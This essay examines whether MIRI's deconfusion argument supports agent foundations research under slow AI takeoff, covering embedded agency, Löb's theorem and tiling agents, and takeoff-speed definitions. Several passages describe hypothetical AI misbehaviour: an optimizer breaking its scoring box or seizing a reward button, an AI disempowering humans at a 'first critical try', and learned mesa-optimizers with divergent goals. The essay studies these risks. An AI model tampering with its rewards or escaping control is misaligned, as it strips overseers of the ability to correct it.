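# Deconfusion as a reason for agent foundations research, whether AI takeoff is fast or slow

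## Agent foundations, takeoff speed and three senses of independence

Agent foundations is research on the basic theory of agents, goals, reasoning and optimization, meant to make advanced AI safe. An agent is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, and optimization is the search for outcomes that score well by some measure. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has been the main organization doing this work since it published a research agenda on the subject in 2014. MIRI calls the core of this work highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which means describing in principle how a reliable agent reasons and decides. Most of the output is mathematics and conceptual argument, whereas empirical alignment work is safety research done by training, testing and inspecting existing AI models.

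One argument for agent foundations research assumes a fast takeoff. If AI goes from human level to far beyond it within days or weeks, nobody will have time to learn from mistakes, so the theory needs to exist beforehand. Another argument, which MIRI named "deconfusion" in 2018, is that people cannot safely aim a powerful optimizer while their basic concepts are muddled. Prominent researchers dispute the fast scenario, so it matters whether deconfusion justifies the research even if takeoff is slow.

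### Agents inside the world they reason about

Standard theories of rational choice put the agent outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to a man playing a video game. He sees the screen and presses the buttons, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in the game. The best-known formal model of such an agent is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every computable environment at once, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is itself uncomputable, so no computable environment could contain it.

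A real agent is part of the world it acts on. It is smaller than that world, is made of the same stuff, can modify itself, and has no clear boundary with its surroundings. Embedded agency is the study of agents in that position. Demski and Garrabrant divide it into four problems but warn that these are thoroughly entangled.

Decision theory is the problem of what it means for such an agent to choose. For example, a robot that wants only money might have to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The natural method is to work out what each action would bring. But a robot that can read its own program may already know which bill it will take, and then it can't use this method for the other bill. In probability theory, calculating the expected result of an action requires dividing by the probability of that action, which is zero for taking the ten if the robot is certain it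 won't.

The problem gets worse if the robot decides by searching for proofs. Let P be the statement "if the robot takes the five it gets $5, and if it takes the ten it gets $0." Suppose the robot looks for a proof of P, takes the five if it finds one, and otherwise takes the ten. If P were provable, the robot would find the proof and take the five. The first half of P would then be true because the robot would get $5, and the second half would be true because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. The robot's own logic is strong enough to prove that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, from 1955, a system that can prove this can also prove P, so a proof of P exists. Given long enough to search, the robot finds it and takes the five.

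People easily take the ten, but nobody can write down what they are doing in a form that still works for an agent with this kind of self-knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant are interested in that gap, and are not predicting that a real machine will make this mistake.

The problem of embedded world-models begins with the fact that an agent smaller than its world can't hold a complete model of that world, least of all one that includes the agent. Such a model is like a map of a road still under construction, when the road crew will see the map and deliberately build a different route. Any map will be wrong, because the map is part of the world it describes. An agent might also know every law of physics and still lack the time to work out what follows from them. Uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, when one hasn't had time to compute them, is called logical uncertainty.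 Ordinary probability theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that anyone who holds a belief knows all of that belief's consequences.

Someone driving to an unfamiliar city plans the route but trusts their later self to work out each step on arrival. Robust delegation is the problem of justifying that kind of trust when the successor is much smarter than the planner. The two might be a person and the AI they build, an AI and an improved version of it, or one agent before and after years of learning. The planner can't check every decision in advance, because predicting the successor's decisions would take the successor's intelligence.

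Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside the agent. A system that builds houses might delegate the staircase to a subsystem, and if that subsystem's only goal is good stairs, it will pursue them at the expense of the house. Such a subsystem can arise without anyone designing it. Machine learning searches a large space of possible programs for one that scores well, and the program it finds may itself search for ways to reach a goal. Researchers call such a program a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Its goal may differ from the one its developers intended.

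### Takeoff speed, timelines and local takeoff

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years. Because "human level" is vague, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a test in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that doesn't rely on it. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins, because output at least doubles over any four years of growth that end with a one-year doubling.

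"Slow" is misleading, because Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. World output takes about 23 years to double at 3 percent annual growth, while doubling in four years takes growth of roughly 19 percent a year. Christiano argued in part that a slow takeoff would bring large effects before superintelligence exists, when people can still react to them. According to Scott Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

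Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is the best-known defender of fast takeoff, thought world output was the wrong thing to measure. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), he predicted that growth would stay near 5 percent a year until the world abruptly ended, because regulation and slow adoption would keep even very capable AI from showing up in the statistics. Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measured AI's abilities instead, using the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The same takeoff can be slow by Davidson's measure and fast by Christiano's. If companies take years to adopt what AI can already do, the climb from 20 to 100 percent might last five years without producing a four-year doubling of world output.

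Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, which concern how long it will be until very capable AI exists. AI could reach human level next year and improve slowly for a decade, or reach it in 2070 and be far beyond it a week later. People easily confuse the two because both affect how much time safety researchers have. Timelines determine how long researchers can work before powerful systems exist, while takeoff speed determines how long they can work with those systems available to study, which is the only time they can observe a nearly superhuman system fail.

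In a local takeoff, a single project or system pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. This is more likely if takeoff is fast, because a six-month lead that would matter little in a ten-year takeoff would be almost decisive in a two-month one. Still, several companies could advance together in a fast takeoff, and one government program could keep its lead through a slow one.

### One try

The single-shot framing is the view that people must align the first sufficiently powerful AI on the first attempt, because they will have no chance to correct a failure. A well-known source for the wording is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), which uses the phrase "the first critical try."

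In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines the critical moment as the first point at which AI could disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on AI not choosing to do so, rather than on its being unable to. Either one system far ahead of the rest or many systems able to succeed together could bring this moment about, so the framing doesn't strictly need a local takeoff. Carlsmith also distinguishes it from a stronger claim often made alongside it, that nobody can learn enough beforehand from work at lower stakes. The moon landing, for example, succeeded at the first attempt because engineers had already learned enough in safer settings.

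Takeoff speed affects how much chance developers have to learn from failures. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, gives the example of jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to ignore its safety rules. Today developers discover a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. They could continue doing this in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they might have to find every such flaw before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

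To take invented numbers, if developers need six months to notice a failure, understand it and train a corrected system, a four-year takeoff allows eight rounds of correction and a one-month takeoff allows none. In the fast case, developers must know before takeoff begins whatever they would have learned in those eight rounds. They can't learn it by experimenting on nearly superhuman systems, because none exist yet, so theory looks like the only remaining source. This makes it natural to pair fast takeoff with agent foundations.

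The inference is weaker than it sounds. A fast takeoff would make advance knowledge very valuable, but it wouldn't make good theory any easier to produce, and developers could still experiment on weaker systems beforehand. A slow takeoff would allow rounds of correction, but these may not be useful. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) makes this point about artificial superintelligence (ASI) using the German invasion of France in 1940. In his account, French planners thought an army would need at least three days, and more likely a week, to cross the Ardennes forest, which left time to move troops into place. The Germans came through gradually, one battalion after another, and France still had no time to rebuild its defenses. Yudkowsky denies that his argument requires AI to win instantly or implies that people should learn everything from theory.

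So the single-shot framing can still apply in a slow takeoff. How strongly it applies depends on how far lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. One reason for worry, according to Carlsmith, is that AI systems might actively work against attempts to learn about their motives. The fall of France is evidence that gradual disasters happen, but we can't use it to estimate how far lessons will carry over between AI systems.

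### What independence could mean

Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, set out the deconfusion argument in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. He argued that advanced AI will apply enormous optimization to the world, and that people cannot aim it precisely enough to be safe while they are confused about what optimization and aiming are. He concluded that researchers should clear up those concepts before such AI arrives.

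The argument includes a deadline, so timelines matter to it, but it includes no takeoff speed. That omission settles at most one of three questions about whether the argument is independent of fast takeoff.

An argument has independence of premises if it doesn't assume a particular takeoff speed, so its conclusion still follows when "takeoff will be fast" is replaced with "takeoff will be slow." Yudkowsky and Soares give an example in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case that superintelligence would kill everyone is independent of takeoff speed, because it requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people. Their argument that humanity must act soon does draw on takeoff speed, because it uses the possibility of rapid self-improvement, which they think is decently likely.

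Independence of history depends on whether anyone made the argument before fast takeoff came under dispute. A reason that appears only after the original reason has run into trouble invites suspicion, though it may be sound. Christiano published *Takeoff speeds* on February 24, 2018, and Soares's update followed on November 22, so the dates seem to count against deconfusion. But the dispute is older than 2018, since Christiano was partly reviving earlier arguments by the economist Robin Hanson, as Alexander notes. The reasoning behind deconfusion may also be older than its name. Its independence therefore depends on when the earliest recognizable version appeared and what its proponents then believed about takeoff.

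The hardest test is independence of priority, which requires that the argument still justify ranking this work above other safety research if takeoff is slow. If takeoff lasts eight years and systems misbehave throughout, clearer concepts are still worth having, but so are experiments on those systems that a one-month takeoff would not allow. A funder who can pay only one salary has to choose between them. Slow takeoff could therefore stop theory from being the top priority without reducing its value, by making other safety research more valuable.

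An argument can pass one test and fail another. The premises of the deconfusion argument might all be correct, yet the work might no longer be the top priority if takeoff is slow. A hypothetical paper from 2003 could argue that, because an AI will rewrite itself into a superintelligence over a weekend, somebody must first prove that its goals will survive the rewriting. Nobody could call that argument a late excuse, but it fails if takeoff is slow. An argument that still puts the work first in a slow takeoff doesn't depend on a fast one. However, an argument that doesn't depend on a fast takeoff may not put the work first in a slow one, and an early date guarantees neither property.

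## Self-modifying AI: a problem first justified by rapid self-improvement

One MIRI research problem is how an AI that rewrites its own code, or builds a successor smarter than itself, can know that the new version will pursue the same goals. The papers on this problem span enough years to check whether deconfusion replaced an older justification for studying it or was a reason from the start.

### An AI that rewrites itself

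A program that is good enough at programming could improve itself. The improved version would be a better programmer, so it could make further improvements. If each round went faster than the last, the program could soon far exceed human ability. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) called such a program a seed AI and thought an extremely fast takeoff was both the most likely outcome and the one with the highest stakes.

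Yudkowsky also had a reason to plan for a fast takeoff whether or not it was likely. A conservative forecaster of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer designing the bridge assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He wanted AI designers to be conservative in the engineer's sense, by assuming that takeoff lasts weeks or hours, that the AI redesigns itself without human help, and that even a single unrecoverable error in the first version is unacceptable. A goal system that survives these conditions should also survive a gentler takeoff.

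On this view, a fast takeoff serves as a test of the design, like a heavy load on a bridge, so designing for it could make sense even to someone who doubts it will happen. But Yudkowsky recommended overdesign especially where it takes very little extra effort, and this mathematical research takes years. Even with the bridge argument, then, the case for the research depends partly on how likely a fast takeoff is.

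In 2001 Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goals to survive programming errors and even radiation flipping bits in its memory. He made a clearer case for mathematical proof in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008). An AI that can edit its own code can change its goals, but it wouldn't necessarily want to. Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. The danger is that an AI might change its goals by mistake. Engineers face a similar problem with a chip that has 155 million transistors, since they can't patch it after it ships. They use formal proofs, which people guide and machines check, and a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten.

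Testing, the seemingly obvious alternative to proof, can leave small risks that accumulate over many rewrites. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The risk of failure is one in 100,000 over ten rewrites, but about 63 percent over a million, and failure is practically certain over a billion. Tests that measure average performance could easily miss a one-in-a-million flaw. Risk doesn't accumulate this way with proofs, because if the axioms are true then every theorem is true, and the millionth proof adds no risk that the first one didn't have.

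Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, used formal logic because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about reasoning. Yudkowsky offered the argument about accumulating risk as background, to explain why something like proof might matter for safe AI. He wanted the total risk of catastrophe not to grow with each self-modification, but denied that he was seeking absolute certainty. One comment defending the paper gave the target as a billion modifications in a row.

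The risk in this argument depends on how many rewrites nobody can undo. Speed matters indirectly, because a fast takeoff leaves people no time to inspect one version before the next arrives. If developers can test every version and go back to the previous one, the case for requiring proof is much weaker.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a very simple agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory T, that the action leads to its goal, G. T might be the standard axioms of arithmetic plus a description of the agent's surroundings. Such agents "tile" if each one approves building another with the same goal and the same way of deciding, like identical tiles repeating across a floor.

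Suppose a parent agent is considering whether to build a successor that also acts only on proofs in T. Write □φ for "T proves φ", and let b be the statement that the successor takes some particular action. The parent has read the successor's code, so it knows that the successor will take the action only after proving that it leads to G:

b → □(b → G)

But the parent needs to know that the action really does lead to G, which is b → G. To get there, it needs T to prove that a T-proof of this claim can be trusted:

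□(b → G) → (b → G)

This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on T presumably believes that what T proves is true. Löb's theorem, which also caused the trouble for the robot choosing between banknotes, makes it a problem:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The symbol ⊢ means "proves." In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ itself. When φ is b → G, this means the parent can trust the successor's proof about an action only if the parent could have proved the same thing without the successor. The parent would have to check every action the successor might take, which leaves little reason to build a smarter successor. Giving T an axiom that everything T proves is true doesn't help, because by Löb's theorem T would then prove every statement, including false ones.

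The theorem follows quickly from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ but doesn't prove φ. Then adding "φ is false" to T gives a consistent theory, U. U proves □φ → φ, because it contains T, and it also proves that φ is false, so it proves that T doesn't prove φ. U can also prove that T fails to prove φ exactly when U is consistent. So U proves its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

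A parent can, however, trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ plus every statement of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ is true." Löb's theorem allows this because the added statements are about proofs in T₀, not proofs in T₁. An agent reasoning in T₁ can therefore approve a successor that reasons in T₀. T₂ extends T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can have a hundred generations of successors, but each reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, even though the agents are supposed to be getting smarter. The last one reasons in T₀ and can't approve another, and starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays that point.

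One proposed solution, called parametric polymorphism, replaces the number with a symbol κ, which stands for some whole number that the theory doesn't specify. The theory also has a rule that if κ is greater than zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. The parent tries to show that its goal will hold for the next κ steps. It handles the first step itself. The successor, reasoning in the same theory, acts only when it can prove that the goal will hold for κ steps after it takes over, and the rule lets the parent trust that proof for κ − 1 steps. With the first step, that makes κ, so the parent can approve the successor. The successor can approve its own successor by the same reasoning, without the theory getting weaker from one generation to the next.

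Yudkowsky and Herreshoff presented their ways around the obstacle as technical devices that left much of the underlying puzzle unsolved. Two larger problems also remained open. A realistic agent's confidence in its successor might not last, because it would rest on probabilities, which new evidence can lower, rather than on proofs. A realistic agent also can't examine every option to find the best one, and if it settles for anything good enough, it might approve a mediocre successor.

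### What the problem was for

The *Tiling Agents* announcement gives a second justification right after the argument about accumulating risk. Yudkowsky admitted that a realistic AI would work nothing like the agents in the paper, but he defended studying them by comparison with chess. A program that would play perfectly given infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov. But someone who can't describe even the idealized program is confused about chess and has no hope of building a player that works on real hardware. Yudkowsky thought the same was probably true of self-modifying AI, though he said he couldn't be certain. MIRI's 2015 method for choosing problems later turned this comparison into a general rule.

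Yudkowsky's chess comparison is very close to the deconfusion argument, which got its name five years later, and it even uses the word "confused." In 2013, though, it was only a reason to start with an unrealistic version of the problem. The reason to care whether a self-modifying AI keeps its goals was accumulating risk. Someone who doubted that AI would ever rewrite itself could have accepted everything Yudkowsky wrote about chess and still seen no reason to work on tiling.

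Readers attacked both justifications in the comments. A machine learning graduate student, whom others called Jacob, doubted that an AI would need proofs to modify itself safely. He suggested borrowing from the theory of martingales, random processes whose expected value stays level. Benja Fallenstein, who soon afterwards co-wrote MIRI's research agenda, worked out what this could mean. In Fallenstein's version, the AI has a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 is a catastrophe from which it can't recover, and its expected score never falls from one step to the next. Because the score can't go above 1, an AI with a score of 0.99 has at least a 99 percent chance of never reaching 0, however many random steps it takes. Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, since nobody knew what the score would measure or how to keep it from falling. That seems right to me, but the example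 does show that a lasting guarantee doesn't have to come from formal logic.

Another commenter, Jonah, criticized the chess comparison. He thought there might be ten billion equally plausible models of advanced AI, so research on any one of them would almost certainly be irrelevant. He said one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky replied that ideas carry over between designs, and that he would be glad to see a paper on how one economy could build another with the same underlying prices. He added that even a wrong model lets people state precisely what is wrong with it, as AIXI had. Jonah answered that the first bridge builders also faced trillions of possible designs and narrowed them down by experiment. Once they knew that a material was too weak, they could rule out every design that used it. He expected safety research to become much easier once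 people could see what advanced AI looked like.

Jonah's objection can be made whether takeoff is fast or slow, but it is stronger if takeoff is slow, because waiting to see what advanced AI looks like is reasonable only if there is time to study it after it appears.

Other commenters thought self-modification was the wrong focus, because any system that learns modifies itself. One thought the paper's agents were distinctive because they could reason about how they would change and judge whether the changes would lead to better decisions. Another doubted that any of the results applied only to AIs that rewrite their code. So by 2013 some participants already saw the problem as one about reasoning agents in general, which would exist at any takeoff speed.

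### From self-improvement to trust

MIRI's 2014 research agenda put the Löbian obstacle under a broader heading, Vingean reflection. The name refers to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict anything smarter than oneself. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, illustrated the idea with Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe it would try to win because they knew how it searched for moves. An agent has to reason about a smarter successor in a similarly abstract way.

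Self-improvement was still the reason for working on this problem. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) expected that people would probably build a system that went on to become or create a superintelligence, rather than build one directly. The outcome would then depend on how well the original system reasoned about its successors. They compared verifying that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement with verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war and has far more room to devise strategies nobody foresaw. They chose formal logic as a starting point because people already use it where reliability must be very high, as in autopilot software.

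They also responded to the suspicion that the Löbian obstacle is an artifact of formal logic by pointing out that many of the same difficulties arise in early attempts to combine logic with probability. This is only a partial answer, because Stuart Armstrong had noted in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents who reason probabilistically, although he didn't show that such agents would tile.

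The agenda also discusses chess, but to justify all the work on highly reliable agent design. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly, by searching the tree of possible moves. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. The conceptual argument had earlier been used to defend one simplified model, and they now used it to justify a whole research program. They still justified work on Vingean reflection separately, by appealing to self-improvement.

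A later version of the agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), dropped "Superintelligence" from the title. Soares and Fallenstein expected the research to help whether smarter-than-human AI arrived in ten years or a hundred. That claim is about timelines and leaves takeoff speed open. A footnote still cites the possibility of an "intelligence explosion," in which smarter machines build still smarter ones. The abstract in MIRI's *New report* (January 2015), which announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on Vingean reflection, also cites this possibility.

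By November 2018 the emphasis had changed. Nate Soares's list of MIRI's contributions to clearer thinking about AI included early statements of the Löbian obstacle, more recent progress on Vingean reflection, and the murder pill argument, usually told with Gandhi as the man who refuses the pill. Soares mentioned in passing that he had solved the original tiling problem while working on something else. To explain why confusion could lead to an AI accident, he used the example of evolution, which optimized humans for spreading their genes but produced people who use birth control. He worried that training an AI could go wrong in the same way, which could happen even if the AI never rewrote itself.

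Researchers are still working on tiling, now as a question about trust. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch the positive results for probabilistic agents that Armstrong had not supplied. People now also build AI that modifies itself. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code and keep an archive of the versions they produce. The name refers to the Gödel machine, an older design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would change itself only after proving the change was an improvement. Sakana's system instead scores each new agent on tasks, which is the kind of testing Yudkowsky considered unsuitable for changes that could be catastrophic. Amin, however, proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that programs able to modify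 themselves be required to supply a proof with each modification, and thinks language models and better verification tools have made the idea worth revisiting.

### Replacement or change of emphasis

A critic could say that MIRI first justified the problem by rapid self-improvement, then found a new justification when that idea lost support. If so, the conceptual argument should first appear after fast takeoff lost support, at about the time the older argument disappears. MIRI's defenders could say that the problem always had two justifications and only the emphasis changed, in which case the early writings should contain both.

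The 2013 announcement is the best evidence for the defenders, because it gives both justifications in consecutive paragraphs, more than four years before Christiano published *Takeoff speeds*. Christiano helped refine the research at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, so the problem clearly interested someone who would become the best-known defender of slow takeoff, though his participation doesn't tell us why he found it worthwhile. People at MIRI also had different reasons for doing technical work. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), one participant said his reasons for turning to it that year differed somewhat from those of Yudkowsky, whose expectations about the future were more concentrated on particular developments.

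The dates support the defenders' case less than they seem to, because fast takeoff was already in dispute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects arguments about rapid self-improvement that the two had been having since 2008, and the chess comparison could in principle have been a response to that dispute. But Yudkowsky put the self-improvement argument first in 2013, MIRI was still using it in 2015, and he was still defending fast takeoff against Christiano in 2021. It is hard to see why he would have needed a substitute for a premise he still held.

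The conceptual argument for studying self-modifying AI came after the concern about self-improvement. In 2001 and 2008, Yudkowsky worried about stable goals because an AI might rewrite itself. The chess comparison came later, with the mathematics, and even then it supported the method, while self-improvement was the reason to care about the problem. By 2018 Soares was treating confusion as a danger in its own right, and the Löbian obstacle counted as progress because it made people less confused. So MIRI didn't invent the conceptual argument to justify keeping the problem, but it did come to rely on that argument much more than Yudkowsky had in 2013.

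## MIRI's 2015 account: problems that unlimited computing power would not solve

In 2013 Yudkowsky used the chess comparison to defend one simplified model of self-modifying AI. In 2015 Nate Soares, who had become MIRI's executive director that June, turned it into a rule for deciding what to work on. *MIRI's Approach* (So8res, 2015), which he posted at the end of July on MIRI's blog and on the forum LessWrong, where his username is So8res, explains the institute's method. It contains most of the deconfusion argument, which MIRI named three years later.

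### A test and three filters

Soares looked for problems that people still couldn't solve if the task were much easier, for example if they had vast computing power and the AI had a very simple goal. If nobody can say how to build a safe AI even then, some piece of theory must be missing, because the assumptions rule out slow hardware and the complexity of human values as the obstacle.

Many problems pass this test, so he kept only those that met three further conditions. The first is that the problem is tractable, meaning that mathematicians can make progress on it now. The second is that it is uncrowded, meaning that ordinary AI research probably won't solve it along the way. The third is that it is critical, meaning that people couldn't safely hand it to an AI without solving it themselves first. As Soares and Fallenstein pointed out in the 2014 agenda, a capable automated engineer could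 improve computer vision even if its own vision were poor, but it is hard to trust an unreliable reasoner to work out what reliable reasoning is.

The agenda had also required that a problem be useful for aligning AI in particular, rather than for building intelligent systems in general. Soares left this requirement out in 2015. He acknowledged that the work might speed up AI when he answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that June. He thought a good theory of logical uncertainty would quite likely bring advanced AI sooner, but he preferred ten years spent on solid foundations to nineteen years of hacks and one year of patches.

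The critical filter is the most relevant to takeoff speed. In a slow takeoff, people would have AI of roughly human ability for years, and it could help with the hard safety problems. Soares's filter is meant to remove any problem that could safely wait for that help. If he applied it correctly, the remaining problems need human work first, however long the takeoff lasts. His argument gives reasons to expect such problems to exist, but it doesn't establish that each problem on MIRI's list is one of them.

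### Programming a computer to make diamond

Suppose someone wants a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, and it doesn't matter where the carbon comes from. Soares wrote that nobody knew how to program the computer to do this.

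He contrasted this with a task that people do know how to program. In his example, an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, waits for answers, and scores them. With enough computing power, a program could treat every possible computer program up to some length as a guess about how the box works. It would discard the guesses that contradict the box's behavior so far, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and choose the answers with the highest predicted scores. This cut-down version of AIXI is hopelessly impractical, but it would get very good at the task, so in principle people know how to solve computer vision.

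This program gives each of its guesses a possible series of actions and gets back a predicted score, without ever having to interpret the guess itself. The box therefore has to be indestructible. Otherwise, the best-scoring plan would very likely be to break it open and make it award the highest score forever.

In the diamond problem, no box gives the program a score. The program has to model the world, predict how each plan would change it, and work out how much diamond each prediction contains. The known method fails at the last step, because a model might predict every camera image perfectly and still be a long string of code in which nobody can find a carbon atom. The program would need to build models that it can inspect, and nobody knew how to write that part, even with unlimited computing power.

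Labeling the carbon by hand works only until the AI learns more physics. Suppose the programmers give it an initial model made of atoms and label the carbon. Later it discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and builds a new model from those. Soares wanted the AI to work out that the old carbon atoms are the new six-proton atoms, and perhaps to ask its users what to do about isotopes, rather than decide that none of these atoms were "true carbon" and search the universe for some. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

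A person could instead press a button whenever the AI does something useful for making diamond. The AI would then have a score to maximize again, and the programmers could identify the button's signal in its model by hand. But the AI could seize the button, just as it could break open the box. Soares also doubted that a person could always get the right behavior from a much smarter system by controlling its rewards.

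Kaj Sotala, commenting on LessWrong, suspected that the assumption of unlimited computing power had distorted the question. An AI with unlimited computing power can replace its whole model of the world with a single true one at the level of atoms. A real AI would keep several models and use the detailed ones only when the extra precision was worth the computing time. It would still have to match carbon in one model to carbon in another, but Sotala thought that anyone building general AI would need to solve this anyway, and that experiments were the best way to do it. If so, other people would work on the problem too, and MIRI had less reason to.

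*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020), a later defense of the method by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, describes assuming unlimited computing power as dropping a constraint to get an easier problem. Any solution to the original problem also solves the easier one, so the easier one can't be harder. But Wentworth conceded in the comments that a problem isn't necessarily hard just because one particular algorithm runs into it. So the unreadability of AIXI's models doesn't show that the diamond problem is hard unless every other known approach also fails.

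### From Poe to Deep Blue

Soares used the history of chess to argue that it helps to solve a problem in principle before trying to solve it in practice. In an 1836 essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Poe argued that no machine could play chess, and he was right that a person was hidden inside this one. He contrasted chess with arithmetic, which Charles Babbage's calculating machine could do because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In *Mechanical Turk (example)*, Yudkowsky (2016) admired Poe's argument for noticing that the explosion in the number of possible moves makes chess hard to compute, but said the argument was still completely wrong.

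Poe lacked the idea of a search tree. To play perfectly by Shannon's method, a machine starts from the current position and draws a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every reply, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. The tree is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine then works backwards from the ends. It marks each position where it is to move with the best result it can reach from there, and each position where its opponent is to move with the worst result the opponent can force on it. When it gets back to the current position, it plays the move that leads to the position with the best mark. Each step is as mechanical as Babbage's arithmetic, although the full tree is far too large for any real computer.

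Soares counted 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, though Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in 1997, which makes 47. Programmers needed several more ideas in between. Yudkowsky's essay *Unbounded analysis* mentions one, alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip branches that can't affect its choice. Soares concluded, as Yudkowsky had in 2013, that someone who knew only what Poe knew wasn't even ready to begin. A practical chess program relies on shortcuts, which are hard to judge without knowing what they approximate.

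Jacob Cannell, who made the most detailed criticisms under the essay, thought this was the wrong lesson for AI. He compared AI to computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and test which ones work, because the trade-offs are too complicated to analyze formally. Soares replied with the example of 1970s expert systems, which used many ad hoc rules to reason from databases of logical sentences. Their builders, he said, could also have said that only messy solutions were possible. Then Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, which made a whole class of ad hoc methods obsolete. Cannell answered that this happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, vision and speech, he said, expert systems dominated for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

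If Cannell is right about the history, people can build powerful AI without the kind of theory Soares wanted. Soares and Fallenstein had already noted in their agenda that applications often come before theory, and they worried that this would happen with superintelligence. Neither Cannell's history nor the chess example shows whether people can make AI safe without theory, because the history is about building powerful AI and nobody needed a chess program to be safe. The chess example supports only the weaker claim that people design and judge programs better when they know what the programs are approximating.

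### Yudkowsky on what the research is for

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three of MIRI's papers. Soares published his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016). An appendix includes an email that Yudkowsky had written earlier about how this research is useful.

Yudkowsky's example was an off switch. At first, people joke that it might be dangerous to be the one holding it. Then they recognize the open problem of giving an AI goals that people can change on demand without the AI wanting to cause or prevent the change. Researchers call this utility indifference. After that, somebody solves it assuming unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with real machine learning. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still thought it was a lot of progress,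 because anyone who had seen it would know not to build the switch without solving the problem.

He thought the world benefited mainly from having problems stated crisply enough for people to see that they are open, and after that from the simple ideas at the core of the solutions. He expected a usable idea to take about three paragraphs and to leave reviewers thinking they could have come up with it themselves. He thought that needing a difficult proof was usually a sign that researchers were still struggling to make sense of a confusing subject.

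This is the deconfusion argument without the name, and it doesn't depend on takeoff speed. Timelines do matter, because Yudkowsky expected much of the benefit to come from future graduate students who would avoid the obvious mistakes, and it takes years to train them. On his account, the research is also hard to evaluate, because a reviewer who has checked a proof still can't easily tell whether a clearer concept will stop somebody from making a mistake in twenty years' time.

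*Unbounded analysis* warns that some errors a test run would have caught go unnoticed, because nobody can run a program that needs impossible amounts of computing power. It also warns that researchers can simplify away the part that confused them. For example, an agent could easily decide whether to trust its successor if it could simulate the successor exactly. But the successor would then have to be smaller than the agent, and the original problem was about trusting something smarter. Yudkowsky thought one sign of this mistake was a paper that was too easy to write.

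### What Soares said about speed

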